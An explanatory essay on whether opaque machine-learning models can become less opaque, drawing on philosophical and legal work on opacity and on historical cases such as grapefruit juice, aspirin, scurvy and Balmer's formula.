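# Can opaque models become less opaque as science advances?

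## What makes a model opaque, and to whom?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that uses patterns in data to predict things such as whether a lung X-ray shows a tumour or how a patient will respond to a drug. Many such models predict well although nobody, including the people who built them, can say why they give the answers they do. Researchers call these models opaque, or "black boxes". Opacity is a person's difficulty in knowing and understanding why a model, or a natural system such as a disease, produces its results. It comes in degrees, and it may change. The legal scholars Price and Rai (2021), in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*, raised the possibility that people will later understand what now looks too complex or too strange. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what we count as opaque, and to whom.

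### Rules that nobody wrote

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote down. A payroll program deducts a certain percentage because someone typed it in, and anyone who can read the code can find the line. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model using data instead. Price and Rai describe the most common form, supervised learning, with an example from medicine. Radiologists go through 100,000 lung X-rays and label the 5,000 that show cancerous tumours. A learning algorithm then runs the images through a model, compares the model's predictions with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring the predictions closer to the labels. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving. The developers then try the model on images they had held back, known as test data, and ideally also on images from an entirely new source.

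No one writes down that a shadow of a certain shape in a certain place means cancer. If the model relies on such a rule, the rule exists only in the values of its parameters. In a neural network, a type of model made of many layers of simple connected units, most of these parameters are weights, and a large network has billions of them. The developers can look up every weight, and they know which data they used and how the learning algorithm made its adjustments. But they lack an account of what the weights do together. This supports Price and Rai's claim that even experts with full access to a model may be unable to understand it.

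In a conventional statistical model such as a linear regression, the analyst picks a small number of inputs, each for a reason, and the software only works out how much weight each one gets. She can usually explain the result because she supplied most of the thinking. A machine-learning model may take in hundreds or thousands of inputs that nobody picked for a causal reason. People use such models because of this breadth, which also makes them hard to explain. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) points out that machine learning can pick up subtle relationships in data that humans overlook or cannot recognise, and that a model full of such relationships can be impossible for a human to parse.

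### Complexity, non-intuitiveness and secrecy

Price and Rai trace opacity to three sources. One is complexity, where a result depends on too many interdependent inputs for even an expert to follow. They mention WAVE, a model that uses patient data to predict which hospital patients are about to become unstable, so that nurses can step in early. In a model of this kind, the meaning of a falling pulse might depend on the patient's age, four drugs and yesterday's temperature, each of which depends on further entries in the record. A doctor could read every number in the model and still be unable to say why the alarm went off for a particular patient. She could still use the model. After hospital staff began using WAVE, the average period of instability became substantially shorter.

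Selbst and Barocas call this property inscrutability and trace it to four features of a model. A model is easier to follow if it is linear, so that the output changes at a constant rate as an input changes. It also helps if the model is monotonic (raising an input always pushes the output the same way) and continuous (a small change in an input never produces a sudden jump in the output). Having few variables, or low dimensionality, helps too, because people can draw a relationship between two or three variables but not more. Selbst and Barocas's minimum test of understanding, borrowed from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in her head and get from the inputs to the right output. A model too complex for that is inscrutable.

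A rule can also be fully visible and still make no sense, a problem called non-intuitiveness. Price and Rai imagine a model that accurately predicts how well a drug will work in a patient, partly from what the patient likes to eat for breakfast. An expert who discovers this rule still doesn't know why breakfast preferences help predict the drug's effect. The correlation could be an artefact, meaning that it does not come from the cause of interest. Income might affect both what people eat and how regularly they take their pills, or the pattern might be a coincidence, of which any large dataset contains many. The correlation could also reflect a real effect of food on the drug, which is quite possible here because grapefruit juice contains chemicals that block an enzyme the body uses to process certain drugs. The expert cannot tell from the rule alone which explanation is true.

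Selbst and Barocas chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because people have no way to reason about these results by intuition, whereas a counterintuitive result goes against what they expected. Their example, taken from the law professor Paul Ohm, is of marketers who know which style of shoe to advertise to a person from the fruit that person eats for breakfast.

Secrecy is the simplest of the three. A developer may withhold the source code, the parameters, the training data, the training process or the finished model, usually to keep an advantage over competitors. For example, Equivant sells COMPAS, software that scores defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend, and treats the algorithm as a trade secret. A judge cited these scores when he justified a six-year prison sentence for a man named Loomis, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could examine how the software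 had calculated them. An algorithm like this might be quite simple to understand if published. Secrecy is the only source of opacity that, as Price and Rai put it, results solely from deliberate choice.

The three often reinforce one another. Complex models are more likely to give non-intuitive results, and a secret model is harder for a competitor to reconstruct from its outputs if it is complex. But a very simple model can be baffling too, as the breakfast example shows.

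This division builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which distinguished opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, opacity due to technical illiteracy, and opacity due to the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people use them. Selbst and Barocas adapted and extended her scheme, mainly to separate inscrutability from non-intuitiveness, which earlier writers had treated as one problem. They argue that inscrutability calls for a sensible description of the rules, and non-intuitiveness for a satisfying explanation of why the rules are what they are. Price and Rai credit both works and keep the separation, but leave out technical illiteracy. That fits their interest in experts, though a cell biologist may well know no more about programming than a layperson does.

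### The model and the part of the world it describes

Price and Rai distinguish system opacity, the opacity of the thing scientists are studying, from tool opacity, the opacity of the machine-learning model they use to study it. Alzheimer's disease has system opacity because, when Price and Rai wrote, its underlying mechanism was still unknown despite billions spent on research. A neural network that predicted who will develop Alzheimer's would add tool opacity. Complexity and non-intuitiveness can make both the disease and the network opaque, but secrecy can affect only the network, because nobody is withholding the mechanism of Alzheimer's.

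The opacity of a model is easily confused with the opacity of the system it predicts, but one can be opaque when the other isn't. A formula that predicted Alzheimer's from a person's age and a single blood test would be easy to read, but the disease would be as poorly understood as before. A neural network trained to predict the swing of a pendulum might be very hard to read, although physicists have understood pendulums for centuries. So when someone reports that a black box has become clearer, we have to ask whether people have learned something about the box or about what it predicts. Price and Rai are mainly interested in what it predicts. They argue that scientists can use an opaque tool to make an opaque system clearer. They are more guarded about the tool itself, writing that "perhaps even" its opacity need not be permanent.

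Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. Most legal writing on black boxes concerns lay people affected by a model's output, such as Loomis, a patient, or someone refused a bank loan. Price and Rai write instead about field experts, scientists who study the system that the model describes, such as biologists or climate scientists. They exclude even doctors and nurses who merely use the software. Lay people and field experts want to know different things. Loomis wanted to see and question the basis of a decision about him, whereas a pharmacologist looking at the breakfast model wants to know whether the correlation is real. She needs the training data and an account of how the developers trained the model, which would be of little use to most patients. Conversely, United States credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone a loan, and an applicant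 may find those reasons helpful even though an economist could learn almost nothing about default from them.

A pharmacologist is an expert on drugs, but the relevant expert on how a neural network computes its answer is a researcher who studies neural networks, who may know nothing about pharmacology. Progress in one of these fields need not bring progress in the other, which complicates the hope that tool opacity will fade.

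### Opaque to someone, at some time

Before machine learning became the main worry, philosophers had tried to define opacity using the example of computer simulation, in which a program calculates step by step how a system such as the climate develops. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the "epistemically relevant elements" of the process, which are roughly the parts that bear on whether and why one should accept its result. He also defined a stronger notion, essential opacity, in which the nature of X makes it impossible for X ever to know all of those elements. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the calculations are too fast and complex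 for any person or group to go through. The definitions don't settle whether he was right about that or whether the claim also holds for neural networks.

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro explains why the two notions behave differently over time. Humphreys' basic notion, which San Pedro calls weak opacity, depends on what the agent knows, so a process that is opaque to someone now can become fully transparent as they learn, even if the process itself doesn't change. Essential opacity depends only on the agent's capacities, which San Pedro assumes to be fixed, so a process that exceeds them now will still exceed them later, however much the agent studies.

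San Pedro argues that opacity is better understood as a matter of degree, though the definition above makes it sound all or nothing. A simulation may be more opaque to a student than to her professor even if neither has full knowledge of it, and one person may find one simulation more opaque than another. Essential opacity then means that a model's opacity to a given kind of agent cannot fall below some level, but the definition does not specify that level. An essentially opaque model could therefore still become much clearer than it is today.

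Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys' definition has a deeper fault, because it is unclear what the "relevant elements" are. If they are large units, such as the state of a simulated climate at a given date, there are few enough for a scientist to know them by reading the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are tiny units, such as single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each addition is relevant to anything.

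Beisbart also argues that a person could know every element and still face opacity. His example is a "super-scientist" called Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the calculations in a simulation and has checked them. She knows that a variable stood above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. She may still not grasp how the later value depends on the earlier one, or be able to say what would have happened if some calculation had gone wrong. Susan lacks understanding, which on the account Beisbart uses includes the ability to reason about cases slightly different from the actual one. One British climate model, for example, predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand why, a scientist would have to be able to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what she would have to alter to get 0.32 metres instead.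 She can change the program and run it again, but Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time, and that an inference which requires so much work is still difficult.

Beisbart himself proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He developed this definition for simulations but intends it to cover other methods too, including machine learning. He notes that it fits well with Burrell's remark that people who receive an algorithm's decision rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it came about. He leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, but there is at least one reason to expect that it is. Climate modellers wrote their model's equations and can appeal to them when explaining an outcome, while the developers of a neural network have no such equations for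 what it has learned.

Beisbart's definition is better suited than Humphreys' to asking whether a model's opacity can change, but it needs one adjustment. He measures how hard a method is to understand for scientists who have just built and applied it for the first time, and he deliberately leaves out those who have since come to understand it much better. Taken strictly, this means that years of work on a model would not make it any less opaque, because the researchers would only have overcome its initial opacity. Restoring Humphreys' reference to a person and a time solves this problem, since we can then compare how hard a model was for a competent scientist to understand in 2020 with how hard the same model is for a competent scientist today.

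### Two meanings of "diminish"

Even so, "the opacity of models diminishes over time" can mean two things, one of which is a claim about a single fixed model. For example, a laboratory may have finished training a neural network in 2020 and left its weights unchanged since. If researchers can now explain more of its answers than they could then, its opacity has diminished in the sense of San Pedro's person who learns more about an unchanged process.

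The claim can also be about successive generations of models, meaning that today's models are better understood now than the models of 2020 were in 2020. This compares different processes as well as different times, and the answer depends on how quickly the models change. Researchers might steadily improve their understanding of a network from 2020 while developers replace it with larger networks that are harder to understand. Each model would then become less opaque over time, even though the models in use would be more opaque than the ones they replaced had been.

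The reverse is possible too. Humphreys says that the opacity would "disappear" if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now handle only by simulation. Scientists would then replace the old simulation with something more transparent, but they would not understand the simulation itself any better.

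## Why would better science make a model less opaque?

Price and Rai reach their claim about the future through an argument for disclosure, which means releasing a model's data, code, training process or weights, either to the public or to vetted experts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the non-intuitive correlations in machine-learning models reflect real causes that experts don't know about yet, while others are artefacts.
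2. Experts can find out which are which by testing them.
3. To do this properly, experts need to know what data the developer used and how it trained the model.
4. Disclosure therefore helps scientists to understand the system that the model describes, and it may eventually make the model itself less opaque.

Price and Rai hedge the last step of this argument heavily. They write only that less secrecy "may eventually" reduce the other sources of opacity, and they add "perhaps even" for tool opacity. The passage is a few lines long and follows a discussion of public trust. In an early footnote, they say that they don't fully address certain aspects of tool opacity and that methods for explaining models interest them mainly as a source of hypotheses about the outside world. They hope for accountable predictions in the short term, robust disclosure in the medium term, and deeper understanding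 after that.

### From breakfast to an enzyme

The breakfast model illustrates these steps. Suppose a company sells software that recommends a dose of a drug for each patient, and explains only that breakfast preferences correlate with the drug's effect. A pharmacologist can't tell from that whether income influences both what patients eat and how well the drug seems to work. Now suppose the company gives her the training data and tells her how it trained the model. She can compare patients who had similar incomes and took their pills equally often. If the correlation vanishes, it was probably an artefact. If it remains, she can look for the foods responsible, notice that grapefruit stands out, and suspect a chemical effect. She can then give some volunteers the drug with grapefruit juice and others the drug with water, and measure how much of the drug reaches their blood. Price and Rai presume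 that experts would eventually identify the true biochemical relationship in a similar way.

Researchers discovered the grapefruit effect without machine learning. Price and Rai say only that a model might have prompted the discovery if nobody had already made it, so their example shows that the process could work. How often it would work depends on the individual steps.

Some strange correlations almost certainly have real causes, but how a laboratory should investigate them depends on the proportion that do. If it is one in three, the laboratory can follow them all up, but if it is one in a thousand, it first needs a quick way to discard most of them.

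Testing may also fail to separate the real causes from the artefacts. If the company never recorded whether patients took their pills, the pharmacologist can't use its data to rule that explanation out. She can still run her trial with the juice, but a climate scientist who finds an odd correlation between two oceans can't experiment on them. Complexity also makes testing harder. The breakfast rule is a single correlation, so it is obvious what to test, but when a prediction depends on three hundred inputs that all modify one another, there may be no single correlation to test. Price and Rai seem aware of this, since they say non-intuitiveness can have a "bright side" and contrast it with "intractable complexity".

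Disclosure isn't strictly necessary. A pharmacologist who had heard only the word "breakfast" could run trials on common breakfast foods until she came to grapefruit. Price and Rai claim only that experts are much less likely to arrive at a properly vetted hypothesis without disclosure. They value it as a relatively cheap first check before anyone pays for experiments. Disclosure would also let experts compare models that different developers trained on different groups of patients, and a disagreement between two models can suggest what to investigate.

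Price and Rai point out that even when a model gets the doses right, knowing which inputs drive it helps to ensure that it keeps working on data unlike its training data. If the breakfast rule were really about income, for example, it would fail in a country where rich and poor people eat the same breakfast. Price and Rai still accept that performance comes first, and doctors already prescribe many drugs although nobody knows quite how they work.

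Suppose the pharmacologist finds the enzyme. She now understands both the body and the model better, because a rule that used to baffle her makes sense, although nobody has changed the model's weights. Non-intuitiveness depends on how a rule compares with what experts already know, so it can fall when they learn some biology. Complexity doesn't depend on this comparison, so the pharmacologist may still be unable to say how the model combines grapefruit with hundreds of other inputs, or why it recommended 20 milligrams for one patient and 30 for the next. Price and Rai's argument is therefore a good reason to expect models to become less non-intuitive as science advances, but very little reason to expect them to seem less complex.

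### Does the pharmacologist need to understand the model?

The philosopher Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to scientists using a model to understand the world is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

Sullivan begins with a model that is easy to follow. In 1971 Thomas Schelling published a simulation of segregation that used a checkerboard and two kinds of coin, which stood for households of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated. This gave a "how-possibly" explanation, because it showed that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city without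 any institutional racism. It didn't show that they had done so in any real city. Researchers first tested the idea empirically about twenty years later and found limited evidence that preferences do play a part. That evidence came from studying people, and examining the model more closely would not have supplied it.

Sullivan thinks the same is true of neural networks, and she compares three that she regards as equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained one, deep patient, on the medical records of over 700,000 people and used it to predict which of 78 medical problems a patient would develop. It raised predictive accuracy by 15% and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, admitted that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The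 researchers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient had taken the test was no help. If so, the model was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not only on signs of the disease. Sullivan thinks deep patient suggests correlations worth investigating but can't yet explain why people fall ill.

Another of her examples is a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Its developers claimed that it outperformed dermatologists. It is no easier to interpret than deep patient, but it has much less link uncertainty because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, and they use it to decide whether to do a biopsy. The model can therefore help them understand why a particular mole needs attention, at least on white skin, which most of the training images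 showed.

At the other extreme is a network that classifies people as gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation. But many of the features the network used came from grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. The network's accuracy therefore gives the theory hardly any support.

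Sullivan argues that opacity can't explain why three equally opaque models differ so much in what we can learn from them. She accepts, however, that people could learn very little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She believes neural networks are less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained them and have indirect ways of checking them, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classification.

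The grapefruit trial is a clear example of reducing link uncertainty. Sullivan's view therefore supports Price and Rai's main claim, that an opaque tool can help us understand an opaque system. But it doesn't support the further suggestion they introduce with "perhaps even", because the pharmacologist could establish the link beyond doubt and still find the network as hard to read as before.

Critics have replied that scientists do need to understand the network itself. They argue that the comparison shows that the link matters, but not that the inside of the network is irrelevant. They also reject Sullivan's analogy with a climate scientist whose program calculates factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). She doesn't need to know which of several methods the program uses, because they all give the same answer and she knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparable definition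 of what a neural network computes. Consider a network that reads handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, and the standard dataset gives the right answer for 70,000 images. For all the others, nobody can write down a short rule that determines the right answer, or one that predicts the network's answer.

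The critics also have a low opinion of saliency maps. A map shows how the network handled one image and may not apply to a very similar one. Some widely used methods also produce much the same map after researchers scramble the network's weights, so those maps can't reveal much about what the network learned.

Much of this dispute is about what "understanding" means. If it means gaining some insight into a subject, Sullivan's claim is plausible but modest, as the critics allow. If it means being able to explain why something happens, they argue that a network can't provide it while the network's own success remains unexplained. The breakfast case partly supports both sides. The pharmacologist can explain the drug's behaviour without understanding the network, as Sullivan would expect, but her explanation is about an enzyme and comes from her trial, and the network contributed only a hint.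 Beisbart continues the debate in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* by asking under what conditions a deep neural network gives people explanatory understanding at all.

In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan moves somewhat closer to her critics' position. She now calls the missing link an external problem of opacity and adds an internal one. Because nobody writes relationships into a machine-learning model by hand, scientists have to extract them after training and make sure that what they extract is faithful to how the model works. The more harm a mistake would cause, the more transparency she thinks they should demand.

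The internal problem affects the breakfast model too. In Price and Rai's version, a second machine-learning program analyzes the first and identifies breakfast as an influence on the prediction, but they concede that explanations of this kind are typically statistical approximations. If the explanation was wrong and breakfast played no part, the pharmacologist might still run her trial and discover the enzyme, but only by luck. She would have learned something true about the drug without learning why the model predicts so well.

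### How a network learns, and what it has learned

The reply to Sullivan treats a neural network's opacity as a single thing, but some philosophers of science divide it into two dimensions. The first is how the network learns, meaning how training changes its weights and how its layers develop. The second is what it has learned, meaning the features of the data that make its predictions succeed. Researchers can investigate either dimension while ignoring the other.

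For example, computer scientists trained networks to sort points on a sphere and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and about the correct answer. The layers first gained information about the answer, then lost information about the input. Other researchers have found that this pattern depends heavily on which mathematical functions the network uses. Even if the pattern held for every network, it would be a finding about training. It wouldn't help anyone understand a disease, because the points could have represented patients, galaxies or nothing.

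Particle physicists trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle, then tested which physical quantities it relied on. They adjusted the data so that a chosen quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how far the network's performance fell. In one version of the simulation, the network could no longer pick out the collisions once they removed the information about the particle's mass. In another version, it kept some of its ability until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off, after which it could only guess. The physicists learned what the network was using without studying how its weights had changed during training.

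A pharmacologist may therefore learn nothing about her drug from progress on how networks learn. She needs to know what her particular network has learned, and even that won't fully explain the biology, because a network can learn an artefact as easily as a cause. Conversely, she could find the enzyme and still not know how training led the network to use grapefruit. Work on understanding the biology doesn't automatically help with understanding the model, or vice versa.

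Better science does sometimes help, though, because people can only recognise a feature inside a network if they have a concept that fits it. The particle physicists could remove mass from the data because they already had the concept of mass and knew how to calculate it. If the network had depended on a quantity no physicist had thought of, they would not have known what to remove.

Progress in chemistry could make the breakfast model less opaque, even if the network and the methods for looking inside it stayed the same. Suppose researchers examined the model before anyone had heard of the enzyme, and found a unit that responds to a handful of foods with nothing obvious in common. They would probably dismiss it as noise. If chemists discovered years later that compounds called furanocoumarins block the enzyme, and published a list of the foods that contain them, the researchers could see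 that the unit responds to the foods on that list. They could then describe the unit as a detector of furanocoumarins and explain why it affects the dose.

This is probably the best case for Price and Rai's "perhaps even", but the researchers need access to the network and a method for finding the unit. The unit also has to respond to something well defined enough to name, and the name has to come from outside the network, because a trained network does not supply scientific concepts along with its predictions. The hardest cases are probably those where scientists explore a field with little theory to guide them and use a network that learned without labels. If such a network pointed to an unexpected phenomenon, they might need a new concept to make sense of it, and new concepts can take decades to develop.

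### Intelligible to whom, and when?

The furanocoumarin case suggests that whether something can be understood depends partly on who is trying to understand it. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003) built a general account on this idea. They argue that having a theory isn't enough for understanding, because scientists also need the skill to apply it. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration, but a physicist who wants to use it on a pendulum has to decide which forces to include and what to leave out. Simplicity, a causal story, or a picture that people can visualise can make a theory easier to use, but which of these qualities help depends on the scientists' abilities, background knowledge and beliefs.

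De Regt and Dieks turn this into a criterion. A theory T is intelligible to scientists in a context C if they "can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For instance, someone who thinks of a gas as many tiny moving balls can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the balls will hit the walls harder and more often. She needs the equations only to work out how much the pressure will rise. Because the criterion depends on context, a theory can be unintelligible to one generation and intelligible to the next, even if the theory stays the same.

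To meet the criterion for the breakfast model, the pharmacologist would have to be able to tell, before running the program, roughly what will happen to the recommended dose if a patient gives up grapefruit. This is a much easier test than Lipton's, which requires a person to work through the whole model in her head. She could pass it even for a model with millions of weights, if she had a good enough feel for how the model behaves. Knowing about the enzyme would help her with grapefruit, but for the model's other inputs she would need other knowledge, including some experience of the model itself.

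De Regt and Dieks were writing about theories, however, and a neural network differs from a theory in an important way. The symbols in a theory of gases stand for things like pressure and temperature, whereas a single weight in a network usually stands for nothing that anyone can name, so an expert can't reason with it. But De Regt's later version of the criterion, in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, requires only that a theory be intelligible in at least one of its representations. By the same reasoning, a network that makes no sense as a list of weights might make sense as a diagram of the features it has learned, if researchers could draw an accurate one.

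Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton’s Argument for Universal Gravitation*, objects that the criterion is too strong because it makes understanding depend on the right match between scientists' skills and the qualities they value in a theory. He uses Christiaan Huygens's response to Newton's theory of gravity to argue that scientists can understand one another's positions, in outline and in mathematical detail, even when they disagree about what the world is like and what counts as a proper explanation. He takes this as a reason to modify the account rather than abandon it. De Regt has told him that the criterion covers only the first step in understanding a theory, which somewhat weakens the objection.

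If Ducheyne is right, experts may be able to understand a model that doesn't fit their idea of an explanation. A pharmacologist who accepts only molecular mechanisms as explanations would say that a rule about breakfast explains nothing. But she could still learn how the rule works and predict what the model will recommend for her next patient, years before anyone found the enzyme.

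## What happened to earlier findings that worked before anyone knew why?

People have often relied on a finding for years, sometimes centuries, before anyone could explain it. If scientists eventually explained most of these findings, that would be some reason to expect them to explain the odd correlations in machine-learning models too. Scientists did eventually explain the best-known cases, but how long that took depended mostly on what else they had to discover first.

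### Grapefruit juice

In the breakfast example, a model leads a pharmacologist to grapefruit, but in reality researchers discovered the effect by accident. According to the review *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin (Bioenhancers)*, researchers in a 1989 study were testing whether alcohol interacts with felodipine, a blood-pressure drug, and used grapefruit juice to mask the taste of the alcohol. The participants had unusually high levels of felodipine in their blood. In a follow-up test on one volunteer, the level was more than five times as high with grapefruit juice as with water.

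Part of the explanation came almost at once. Researchers found that orange juice didn't have this effect, and that grapefruit juice didn't either when they injected the drug into a vein. An injected drug bypasses the gut, so the juice was probably interfering with something there. According to Harder's *Nabbed*, researchers discovered around 1990 that grapefruit inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme that helps process about half of all prescription drugs.

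Researchers did not confirm until 2006 that furanocoumarins were responsible. In the trial described in *Culprit in Grapefruit Juice Drug Interaction Identified*, they removed about 99% of these compounds from grapefruit juice and left its other main ingredients in. Eighteen healthy volunteers then took felodipine with the altered juice, ordinary grapefruit juice and orange juice on separate occasions. Ordinary grapefruit juice roughly doubled their exposure to the drug compared with orange juice, and the altered juice had no such effect. The particle physicists used the same strategy when they removed mass from their data.

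The trial explained the average effect of grapefruit juice but not the differences between people. Even with orange juice, one volunteer's exposure to felodipine was about five times another's. A doctor who knew all about furanocoumarins would still need more information to choose a dose.

### Aspirin

Aspirin took much longer to explain. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) begins the drug's history with Edward Stone, an English clergyman who reported in 1763 that powdered willow bark relieved agues, or fevers. Stone tried the bark because it tasted bitter, like the Peruvian bark that people already used against malaria, and because willows grow in damp places, where he thought agues arose. He believed that remedies often lie close to the causes of disease. Neither reason was sound, but the bark worked. He gave it to about 50 people over five years, and nearly all of them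 recovered.

A few patients, whose fevers returned every few days, got only partly better until Stone added some Peruvian bark to the willow bark. Wood suggests that these patients had malaria. Peruvian bark contains quinine, which kills the malaria parasite, whereas willow bark only reduces fever and pain. Stone was right that willow bark helped with fevers, but he mistook it for a milder version of the same cure.

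Chemists isolated the active ingredient in the 1820s and described the structure of acetylsalicylic acid, the compound in aspirin, in 1869. Bayer produced a stable form in 1897 and sold it very successfully before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane and his colleagues explained how aspirin works by showing that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Vane could not have had this idea much earlier. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (1982) describes how two researchers independently discovered the first prostaglandin in the 1930s, and Sune Bergström's group purified two prostaglandins in the 1950s and worked out that the body makes them from fatty acids. Vane's group had also developed a technique for measuring such substances while living tissue was releasing them.

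Once these pieces were in place, the test was quick. The Rheumatologist quotes Vane as recalling that the idea came to him over a weekend. On Monday morning he ground up guinea pig lungs, added arachidonic acid (the fatty acid the body uses to make prostaglandins), and measured the result.

Drug companies tried to build on this explanation. Aspirin blocks two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Because the stomach lining contains COX-1, the companies expected that blocking only COX-2 would relieve pain without causing stomach bleeding. The drugs they designed to do this increased heart attacks and strokes, and manufacturers withdrew most of them. Wood explains that blood vessels seem to use COX-2 to make a substance that prevents clots, while the COX-1 in platelets helps make one that promotes them. Vane's explanation was correct but left out effects that mattered to patients.

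### Citrus and scurvy

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy, including cider, vinegar and sea water. The pair given two oranges and a lemon each day recovered fastest, and one of them was fit for duty after six days. In his *Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753), Lind still blamed the disease largely on damp air that blocked perspiration, not on a lack of something in food. He recommended preserving citrus juice by heating it down to a syrup, which destroys much of the vitamin C.

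The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy nearly vanished from its ships. In the 1860s, the Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to Caribbean limes. Many doctors assumed that the acid prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as acidic as lemons. But limes contain much less vitamin C, and processing and storage destroyed much of it. Hardly anyone noticed the difference at first, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors got fresh food in port. When men on a British Arctic expedition that set out in 1875 developed scurvy despite carrying lime juice, doctors began to doubt that citrus worked at all. Some blamed poisons in badly preserved meat instead.

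Lind's book and the Navy's records still existed, but they didn't explain why citrus prevents scurvy. The knowledge failed because people who didn't know which property of lemons mattered couldn't tell whether limes would work too. Price and Rai have much the same worry about models applied to unfamiliar data.

The explanation began with another accident. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs on grain while studying beriberi, a different disease, and the animals developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, like humans, can't make their own vitamin C. Most mammals can, including rats, so the same experiment on rats would not have produced scurvy. Scientists could now test foods on guinea pigs, and within a few years they also had the concept of a vitamin, a substance the body needs in tiny amounts. During the First World War, researchers in London used guinea pigs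 to compare limes with lemons and found the limes much less effective against scurvy. In 1932, 185 years after Lind's trial, two groups identified vitamin C as a compound that Albert Szent-Györgyi had isolated a few years earlier.

### Balmer's formula

Hot hydrogen gives off light at only a few visible wavelengths, which appear as separate coloured lines when the light passes through a prism. By the 1880s physicists had measured four of these lines very precisely but had no idea why they fell where they did. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula that fitted all four:

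λ = B × n² / (n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength, n is 3, 4, 5 or 6, and B is 364.56 nanometres, which Balmer chose because it made the formula fit. For the red line, n is 3, so the fraction is 9/5. Multiplying 364.56 by 9/5 gives 656.21 nanometres, which agrees with the measured value to within a few thousandths of a nanometre. The formula also gave the right wavelengths for ultraviolet lines that Balmer hadn't used.

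Niels Bohr, who was born in the year Balmer published, explained the formula in 1913. His argument can be put like this:

1. A hydrogen atom has one electron, which circles the nucleus because of their electrical attraction.
2. The electron can only occupy certain orbits, those in which its mass times its speed times the radius is a whole number n multiplied by h/2π. (The constant h, which Max Planck introduced in 1900, relates the energy of light to its frequency.)
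3. It follows from these two conditions that the electron's energy in orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to atoms.
4. When the electron drops from orbit n to orbit 2, the atom gives off light with the energy it has lost, which is 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/n²) electronvolts.

For the red line, the electron drops from orbit 3 to orbit 2 and loses 13.6 × 5/36, or about 1.89 electronvolts. Light of that energy has a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Bohr could also explain where Balmer's B came from: it equals 4hc/13.6, or about 365 nanometres, where c is the speed of light.

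Bohr also used his explanation to show that some lines in starlight that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen came from helium atoms that had lost an electron. However, he had assumed that only certain orbits were possible, and he couldn't say why an electron in one of them didn't radiate its energy away, as the physics of the time predicted it would. In 1926, physicists used a more general theory, quantum mechanics, to derive the energies Bohr had calculated.

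This case is perhaps the closest to a machine-learning model, because what needed explaining was a predictive rule that someone had fitted to data. But the rule was simple enough for a schoolchild to use, and it was opaque only because it was non-intuitive. In 1885 nobody had discovered the electron, the nucleus or Planck's constant, so even the best physicist could have studied the formula for years without finding out why it worked.

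### Gravity: explanation or habit?

Physicists accepted Newton's theory of gravity (1687) long before anyone proposed a successful mechanism. The theory describes how strongly two bodies attract each other but not how the attraction crosses the space between them. Most natural philosophers of the time believed that one body could move another only by touching it, or by pushing on something in between. Huygens told Leibniz in 1690 that he found the principle of attraction absurd.

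Newton's defence, as Ducheyne reconstructs it, was to distinguish proximate causes from remote ones. Gravity is the proximate cause of the planets' orbits. It presumably has a cause too, but Newton said he didn't know it and declined to guess. He compared himself to someone who understands how the wheels of a clock depend on one another without knowing why the weight that drives them falls. He argued that we could never explain anything if we had to know the cause of every cause.

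That seems right, and it applies to the other cases too. Vane found the proximate cause of pain relief, and Bohr found the proximate cause of the hydrogen lines. But Huygens might have replied that Newton had stopped at the point that needed explaining.

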